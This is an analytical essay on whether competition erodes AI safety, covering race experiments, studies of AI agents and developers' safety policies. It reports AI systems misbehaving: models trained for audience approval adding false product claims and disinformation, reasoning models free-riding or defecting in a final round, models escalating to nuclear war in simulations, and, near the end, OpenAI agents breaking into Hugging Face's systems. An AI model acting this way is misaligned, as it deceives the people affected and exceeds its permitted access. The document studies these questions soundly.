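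The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing how the first groups behaved. The group with this cap played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison. But the groups took part at different times, and 69% of the participants in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

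After the results refuted their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. These exploratory findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest result is that people tended to match their opponent's last move. In the fullest model, the coefficient for the opponent having just played Unsafe is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, this would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. The effect is smaller in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered to test attitudes to risk, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. There the coefficient is 0.282 (p = 0.057), equivalent to a rise from 50% to 57%. Some of the larger estimate may reflect lasting differences between pairs, but the smaller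 one may be too low, since two players who keep provoking each other would also have a high baseline.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in the model that includes the player's first choice in the race, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the model that leaves it out. For players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the coefficients add up to a slight tendency in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe play by those who were ahead.

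Under these rules, a player can be behind only by having played Unsafe less often than the opponent. Players who were behind had therefore been more cautious up to that point, and cautious people may stay cautious, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this in any race without a tie.

### The four-strategy model

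To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which four strategies spread through a population according to how much they earn. *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* make the same choice every round. *Conditionally Safe* starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's previous choice. *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* does the same but starts with Unsafe.

The model first works out what each strategy earns on average against each of the others. Simulated players then compare their earnings and may copy one another. A player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

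1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*A − *f*B)))

where *f*A and *f*B are the two strategies' earnings and β is the strength of selection. Players also occasionally switch to a strategy at random, at a rate µ. After many rounds of copying, the model predicts how common each strategy will be.

With strong selection (β = 2), *Always Unsafe* dominates under the 10% cap, *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* under the 60% cap and *Conditionally Safe* under the 90% cap. *Conditionally Safe* does well under the 90% cap because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe opponent and loses the race. It therefore keeps its round payments, while the winner will probably lose everything.

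This version predicts that people will almost always play Unsafe when the cap is 60% and almost never when it is 90%. The participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps.

The experiment supports the model only loosely. The model fits the data best with β = 0.01 and µ = 0.05. At that strength, a player who sees someone earning 10 units more copies them with a probability of 52.5%, which is close to chance. Weak selection and frequent random switching push the population towards an even mix of the four strategies, which plays Unsafe exactly half the time whatever the cap. The model could therefore come close to the observed rates of 56% to 64% while explaining little about how people play. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing the regression results. In the model's favour, an updated version had predicted a clearer difference at a lower cap before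 they collected data for the 10% group, and the raw figures went in that direction.

### No group without a rival

Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't measure how much competition increased Unsafe play. Some people might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because it paid more in every round. The experiment does suggest that people in a race respond to what the other player does. If companies behave similarly, one company dropping a safety test could lead others to drop theirs, and visible restraint could also spread.

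The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas much of the concern about AI is about harm to people outside the race. People might take more care if their risks endangered strangers, or less because they would not suffer themselves. And the pairs could not agree on a rule with each other, so the experiment could not test whether competition undermines a shared standard.

A direct test would randomly assign some participants to race and others to develop alone, with the same payments and risks in each round. The lone developers would receive a fixed 50 units for finishing, the average prize for a racer before any setback. The difference in Unsafe play between the two groups would measure the effect of competing for the prize. Random head starts would help isolate the effect of falling behind, because the players behind would no longer be the more cautious ones. Setbacks could take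 money from a charity instead of the player. To test the claim about standards, pairs could vote before the race on a binding fine for Unsafe play by either player. If rivalry obstructs standards, fewer pairs should accept the fine as the gap between winning and losing grows.

### Experiments that vary competition

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The largest, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), had 45 research teams each design an online experiment with a competitive group and a control group. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p per correct answer. Those in the competitive group could earn another 70p by reporting a higher score than a rival, so lying helped them win, much as skipping safety tests might help a company.

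Across all 45 designs and 18,123 participants, competition made behaviour less moral by about 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52% of the time. The effect was not clearly larger in the designs where immoral behaviour helped people win.

Results varied so much between designs that Huber and colleagues estimated a single design could plausibly show anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial effect of 0.31. This is a reason not to rely on any one experiment, including the race. The stakes were small and the participants were strangers, so the average effect may not apply to executives with billions of dollars at risk. But it does not support the idea that competition reliably makes people much less scrupulous.

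One of the 45 teams found a possible parallel to falling behind in a race. A team member describes the experiment in Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* (2023). Pairs played a number-guessing game, and then each person played a separate game that measured honesty. Losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners didn't change. This finding was also exploratory, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared. Losers could no longer change the result of the guessing game by cheating, so resentment may explain their dishonesty better than a wish to catch up.

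Spadoni and Potters (2018) studied risk-taking directly in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, which compared two-player with eight-player contests. They also varied whether a better performance won outright or only improved the chance of winning. Players were especially inclined to take risks when they had many rivals and the best performance won outright. This broadly agrees with the 2016 race model, where more teams usually mean more danger.

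*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) reports contrary evidence from a laboratory experiment. People seemed to take risks partly for the sake of gambling itself, and the contest's incentives may have weakened that inclination. If so, some Unsafe choices in a race could come from a taste for gambling that has little to do with the rival. Players in all these contests risked only their own results, so the contests don't show whether competition makes people willing to endanger others.

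### Races in which players could negotiate

Players can make agreements in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the race to transformative AI. Teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. They negotiate, choose policies and divide their resources among research projects, and they can keep some of their actions secret. If any team deploys an unsafe system at the end, the outcome is bad for everyone.

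Between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 simulation games, and they report the lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Some teams signed agreements to slow down but secretly carried on. Teams often began negotiating only near the end of a game, and the agreements they rushed into tended to break down. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification.

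These games include the bargaining and shared danger that the laboratory race lacks, but they are weaker evidence about cause and effect. The exercise was designed to resemble a race, and there was no version without one for comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped to design it, decided the results of players' actions and interpreted the games. They relied partly on memory, because they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most games also included people who worked on AI or were training to, who may have expected a race.

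## AI agents that compete for customers, resources and military advantage

In the laboratory race, people decided whether to take risks. When companies compete through AI agents, the outcome also depends on which versions of an agent developers keep. Competition could therefore change the agents even if nobody decides to lower a standard.

### How a trait could spread

Suppose several developers sell agents that write product descriptions for online shops, and the shops pay for the agent whose descriptions sell the most. Each developer then trains its agent on the descriptions that sold well and discards the rest. Some of them sold well because they were clear and others because they made false claims, and training on sales alone rewards both. A developer whose agent avoids false claims loses customers until it copies its competitors or leaves the market.

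A small advantage can compound. Suppose that 2% of descriptions contain a false claim, that shoppers see two descriptions at a time, and that a false one beats an honest one 60% of the time. False descriptions then make up 2.4% of the winners. If each retrained agent reproduces the share among the previous round's winners, the share reaches about 11% after ten rounds.

Competition for sales may not select for AI agents that lie. Lying may not help sales, buyers may punish it, or developers may remove false claims before training. Competition can also lead to dishonesty without selection, because a shop can tell its agent to lie. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with requests to be dishonest 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people.

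### Selling to simulated customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training for customers' approval makes models less honest, using two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing pitches for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who commented on two pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred and on the model's reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

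They repeated this with campaign statements based on the biographies of US congressional candidates and with social media posts based on news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

To measure success, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version for the simulated audience's approval, so 50% is a draw. To measure harm, they asked GPT-4o to check each message against its source. These are the results for text feedback:

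| Market | Model | Contests won after training | Harm measured | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
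| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch for a watch case, a trained model described the material as silicone, which the original description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it gave the death toll as 80, while the news article said at least 78. Populist rhetoric rose in the campaign statements from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou count this as misalignment, though such rhetoric might accurately reflect the views of a populist candidate.

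The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media means GPT-4o flagged about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 test posts instead of 17, which is still a substantial change. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and in two of the checks it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. The whole rise comes from the third. The abstract also pairs this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but Llama made that gain under the other training method, where false claims rose by only 5.7%.

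Two rows of the table don't fit the idea that models lie more because lying wins. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful, so some of the rise in falsehood may come from retraining itself. Training another copy on pitches picked at random would separate the two effects.

Deception also can't account for most of Llama's gain in sales, unless GPT-4o missed many false claims. Even if every flagged pitch won only because it was false, that would explain only 2.6 points of the 5.9-point gain. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but such a small sample can't rule out a few missed falsehoods in every hundred pitches. If the figures are roughly right, a developer could discard the false pitches and keep most of the extra sales, so a shared standard against false claims would reduce its members'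 sales only slightly.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about rivalry than its framing suggests. During training, the competing pitches came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train its agent the same way. El and Zou therefore measured the effect of optimising for an audience's approval. Competition matters if it makes companies optimise harder than they otherwise would, but El and Zou did not test this. They also trained each model in a single pass, so their results do not show whether the harm would keep growing over repeated rounds.

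### Would real buyers punish a lie?

Simulated customers can't inspect the product they are sold. To test whether the results depended on the choice of simulated audience, El and Zou built a second audience from ages, incomes and similar details instead of life stories. The trained models still won, usually by a larger margin. Averaged over both models and both methods, false product claims rose by 18% and populism by 19%. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%, whereas it had risen by 22% with the first audience. Some of the harm therefore depends on the audience.

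Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them over its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. However, they only read the descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They never received a product, so they could not find out that a claim was false.

In a real shop, returns could make a false sales pitch unprofitable. Suppose an honest pitch sells 50 watch cases to 100 shoppers and a false one sells 56, at a profit of $5 each. The false pitch earns the shop an extra $30. If each return costs the shop $10 in postage and lost profit, three returns cancel the gain, and a bad review might cost more. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. This protection should work best for claims that buyers can check. It should be weaker for voters, who may never learn that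 a campaign statement was false, and for readers, who have no product to return.

Customers may also send AI agents to shop for them instead of reading pitches themselves. El and Zou point out that this would make a simulated customer a realistic one. How easily sellers could fool these agents would depend on whether the agents check claims and remember who misled them.

The law can penalize deception that buyers don't punish. US consumer law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and it applies to a seller's competitors too. AI developers can also refuse to train models for some uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, OpenAI's system rejected the election task because OpenAI bars training on election content. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

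### Free-riding on a common pool

Companies also share things that none of them owns, such as public trust in AI or the attention of a safety regulator. Economists study such cases with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven AI agents played 15 rounds of such a game.

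In each round, each of the seven agents receives 20 tokens and keeps whatever it doesn't contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents. If all seven contribute everything, the pool grows from 140 tokens to 224, and each agent gets 32. If one agent contributes nothing, the pool grows from 120 to 192, and each agent gets 27.4. The free rider also keeps its original 20 tokens, so it ends with 47.4. Every agent has the same incentive to contribute nothing, but if all seven do so, each ends with only 20.

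Each round, the agents could choose between a group with no sanctions and one where members could use a separate allowance to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In the example, free-riding gains an agent 15.4 tokens, so if each of the six others spent one token on punishing it, the agent would lose more than it gained. But each contributor has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

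Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. Of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 tokens and free-rode 51% of the time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

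A third reasoning model, o3-mini, complicates this result because it cooperated more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest, but its earnings fell and it used punishment more heavily relative to rewards. The highest setting and o1-preview each had only one run, and all these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

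Studies from 2026 test the general claim about reasoning with other games and newer models instead of repeating the experiment. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, including public-goods games and a dilemma over a shared resource. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company that built a model explained more of the variation than the model's reasoning capability, size or generation.

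The ranking calls for some caution because the cheaper models played against each other, while the most advanced ones played only fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative if its opponents cooperate more. But the opponents' behavior can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent had just cooperated.

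In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT gave more weight to the other player's strategy than non-reasoning models did. The reasoning versions cooperated every time in a game where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, although each model played only once per condition. Reasoning may therefore make models better at following a game's incentives, including an incentive to free-ride, which could explain why it can look selfish in one game and helpful in another.

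Factors other than competition can also lower cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports tests of models in a prisoner's dilemma with explicit reasoning turned off. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in both cases.

Affonso's results don't show the industry-wide fall in cooperation that we would expect if market competition were steadily favouring selfish agents. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's fast models from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar period. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. These differences probably come from how each company trains its models, and there is no sign that customers chose models for how cooperative they were. But a company that upgrades its purchasing agent could get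 a much less cooperative one without knowing it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put models in a contest where one side's gain was the other's loss, whereas both sides can gain when selling to customers or sharing resources. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

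On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. Random accidents sometimes escalated a nuclear move beyond what the model had chosen.

Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games and that 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The 95% figure may be too high because it counts every move at or above "limited nuclear use" on the ladder, including two higher steps that are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

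The rules explain part of this. A side that escalated further than its rival gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded more. Deaths did not affect the score, so a disaster could count as no worse than a defeat, as in the 2016 race model. The game therefore doesn't represent the choice facing a real leader who would rather lose a province than a city.

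The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, each leader learned that the enemy was about to strike first and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the destruction of the regime, and the prompt included the line "all options must be considered". Both scenarios had deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but it won six of eight with a deadline and crossed the tactical threshold in all eight. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure but concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' content.

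Still, the rules didn't force every game to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself in a different scenario, nuclear use began on the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained against an equally restrained opponent, but it lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude.

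Suppose a defence ministry used this tournament to choose a model to advise its commanders. It would get Claude, which escalated steadily, if it went by the open-ended games, and GPT-5.2 in its most aggressive form if it went by the games with deadlines. Either way, it would be selecting for escalation because its test rewarded it. A test that also scored lives saved might produce a different winner.

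Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, though armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions. For those uses, the change in GPT-5.2 is more informative than the number of simulated strikes, because it suggests that a model can pass a safety test in one setting and behave differently in another. Payne also describes a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne's percentages can't predict what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis, because they come from only 21 games and three models that newer ones have since replaced.

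### Training an agent to cooperate

Developers could train agents directly to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that training agents against a wide variety of opponents is enough to produce cooperation. The agents learn to work out during a game what kind of player they face, and to adapt. Because they adapt, an opponent can push them to cooperate by reducing what they gain from defecting. When two such agents push each other this way, both end up cooperating. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, which requires no change to the agents' rewards. An agent learns to predict how the other player will respond to each action it might take.

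A developer probably would not gain from being the only one to use such training if its agent always cooperates. In the public-goods game, a lone contributor among six free riders ends the round with 4.6 tokens, while each free rider has 24.6.

An agent that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move does much better. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over safety tests, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 4 while its opponent got 0. Over ten rounds, two reciprocating agents score 30 points each. Against an agent that always defects, a reciprocating agent loses the first round and then defects too, so it scores 9 and the defector scores 13. Two agents that always defect score 10 each.

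Now suppose that one developer supplies a share *p* of all the agents in a market and trains them to reciprocate, while every rival's agent defects. If agents meet at random, this developer's customers average 9 + 21*p* points and its rivals' customers average 10 + 3*p*. The developer's customers do better once *p* exceeds one in 18, or about 6%. A developer of that size could profit from cooperative training without waiting for its rivals, because its customers' agents would often meet each other, but a small newcomer could not.

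This result holds only if agents deal with each other repeatedly, know whom they are facing and can see what the other did last time. In a single encounter, the reciprocating agent loses to a defector. An agent may also cooperate only until the last round. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro mostly cooperated through the ninth round of ten and always defected in the last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Over the whole game, it came close to the reciprocating strategy, cooperating 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection.

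How buyers measure success matters as much. In the example, a defector never earns less than its opponent, and it beats the reciprocating agent 13 to 9. A buyer who judges agents by which one earned more in each deal will choose the defector, even where the reciprocating agent earns more overall. This is one way that selection on relative performance, the case that worried Hammond and colleagues, could favour worse behaviour. In a contest for one sale or one piece of territory, though, only relative performance counts, so reciprocity helps little.

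Cooperative training also needs limits on whom the agent cooperates with, or rival sellers' agents could end up colluding.

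## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause, and the pauses that followed

Experiments with small prizes or simulated customers are only weak evidence of how companies behave when billions of dollars are at stake. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew a promise to stop building more powerful AI if its safeguards fell behind, and gave competition as the main reason. But in the same year, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI each paused some work without waiting for others to do the same.

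### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted dangerous capabilities into AI Safety Levels and assigned safeguards to each level. For instance, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would need strong protection against misuse and theft before Anthropic released it. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, it pledged to pause development and release until it could.

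The pledge had an exception based on rivals' behaviour from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to stop. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

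Anthropic had also relaxed the policy before without citing rivals. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had since defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level, though it had not published the detailed warning tests it once promised. In the same month it stopped requiring third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to harm. Competition may have been an unstated cause of these changes, but a company may also revise an untried policy because parts of it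 don't work.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its third-level safeguards unconditionally. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone.

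Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than hard commitments. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

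Anthropic attributes the withdrawal to a collective action problem. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

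Anthropic's argument is strongest if rivals would ignore a pause, because a pause could otherwise lead them to make their own AI safer. Suppose, as in the 2016 race model, that only the winner's safety matters. Company A's AI has an 80% chance of working safely, company B's has a 40% chance, and each company is equally likely to win. The overall risk of disaster is 40%. If A pauses to perfect its safeguards and B is then certain to win, the risk rises to 60%. But if A's pause persuades B to raise its own safety to 80%, the risk falls to 20%, even though A loses.

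It also assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than the others. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if all of them do, each has a reason to carry on.

### Three promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three conditional commitments:

| Condition | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic must do | Does it require delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
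| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has matched them |
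| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Below that level, Anthropic has no conditional duty to delay anything.

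The promises leave a gap even above that level. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. It only has to try to copy the careful competitor's better safeguards, and only if they would cost it no more than they cost the competitor. Anthropic gave this situation, a close race with a careless rival, as its reason for rewriting the policy.

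The condition about competitors' safety is also hard to meet because it covers all of them. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of proving that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all four would do so would be 41%. A single secretive company could release Anthropic from the promise even if that company's safeguards were good. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies and will have to use its best judgement.

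Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, but with the opposite default. Anthropic used to start with strong planned safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. In a stag hunt, this difference could decide the outcome. If two companies both followed the old rule, they would start with strong safeguards and have no reason to drop them. If both followed the new rule, each could wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

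Later versions keep all three promises. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances it thought appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, goes slightly further, saying that the company "would strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, though this wording doesn't require one.

Version 3.4 also redefines the threshold, so that a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The doubling may not be far off. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about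 twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

Anthropic's main American competitors had already written similar exceptions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

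Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 has a looser clause. The company presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar. It doesn't specify how much evidence it needs or set a minimum level of protection.

OpenAI therefore needs evidence that a rival is careless before it lowers its safeguards, while Anthropic doesn't have to match its rivals' safeguards until it has evidence that they are careful. When companies know little about one another, OpenAI's clause is safer. But the clause sets a low minimum if the careless rival has hardly any safeguards, because OpenAI could easily be more protective than that rival.

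### A broken promise or an honest one

Many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and some said they had lost trust in Anthropic because of the rewrite. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still expect the change to make it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks an explicit promise attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report explaining why it went ahead.

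Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the change at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment. His account fits the 2024 exception better than the much narrower 2023 one.

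He also argues that adequate regulation looked unlikely and that no one can currently meet the strictest security standard. Declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models were still below that level.

Williams and Freund mostly accept this defence. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because a company relying on an exception would be tempted to argue that its own model added little to the danger. Version 3.0 still lets Anthropic justify a release by comparing its models with its rivals', so the temptation remains. However, Anthropic must now publish the comparison, and its board and trust must approve the report when the comparison plays a major part.

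Some of Karnofsky's reasons would apply even to a company with no rivals, which would also find the strictest security impossible and be tempted to understate the danger of its models. But such a company could wait for better security and lose only revenue, whereas Anthropic expected to lose its position as well. Competition was probably a cause of the decision, though cost alone might have led to the same result.

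Anthropic's explanation is more credible if the company supports rules that would bind its rivals equally. In March, Williams and Freund found its lobbying for such rules weaker than its own reasoning implied it should be. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress for mandatory testing and a legal limit on the pace of AI development. His request supports the explanation but isn't conclusive, because big companies can gain from regulation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that such laws would let the leading developers write the rules and shut others out.

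### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push its rivals to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect with some customers and the media.

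The spread of safety policies fits this account. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, and these frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But governments were also asking developers for such policies, so the number doesn't show how much of the spread was due to competition.

In 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes both commitments but says that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

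Recruitment can sustain a practice only if the company gains more from the practice than it gives up. A company gives up little by adopting a whistleblower policy, which may attract good engineers. A developer that paused for six months could lose its lead, and the pause would have to attract a great many engineers to make up for that. The third conditional promise has the same limit, since Anthropic only has to try to match safeguards that it could adopt without giving up more than its competitor did.

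Imitation can lower standards too. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks. Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real". He also says the race to the top works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safeguards, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safeguards are inadequate.

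### Companies that paused alone

If competition made unilateral restraint impossible, no leading developer would have paused in 2026. Several did.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents and bad test results. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then suspended one type of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that type until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

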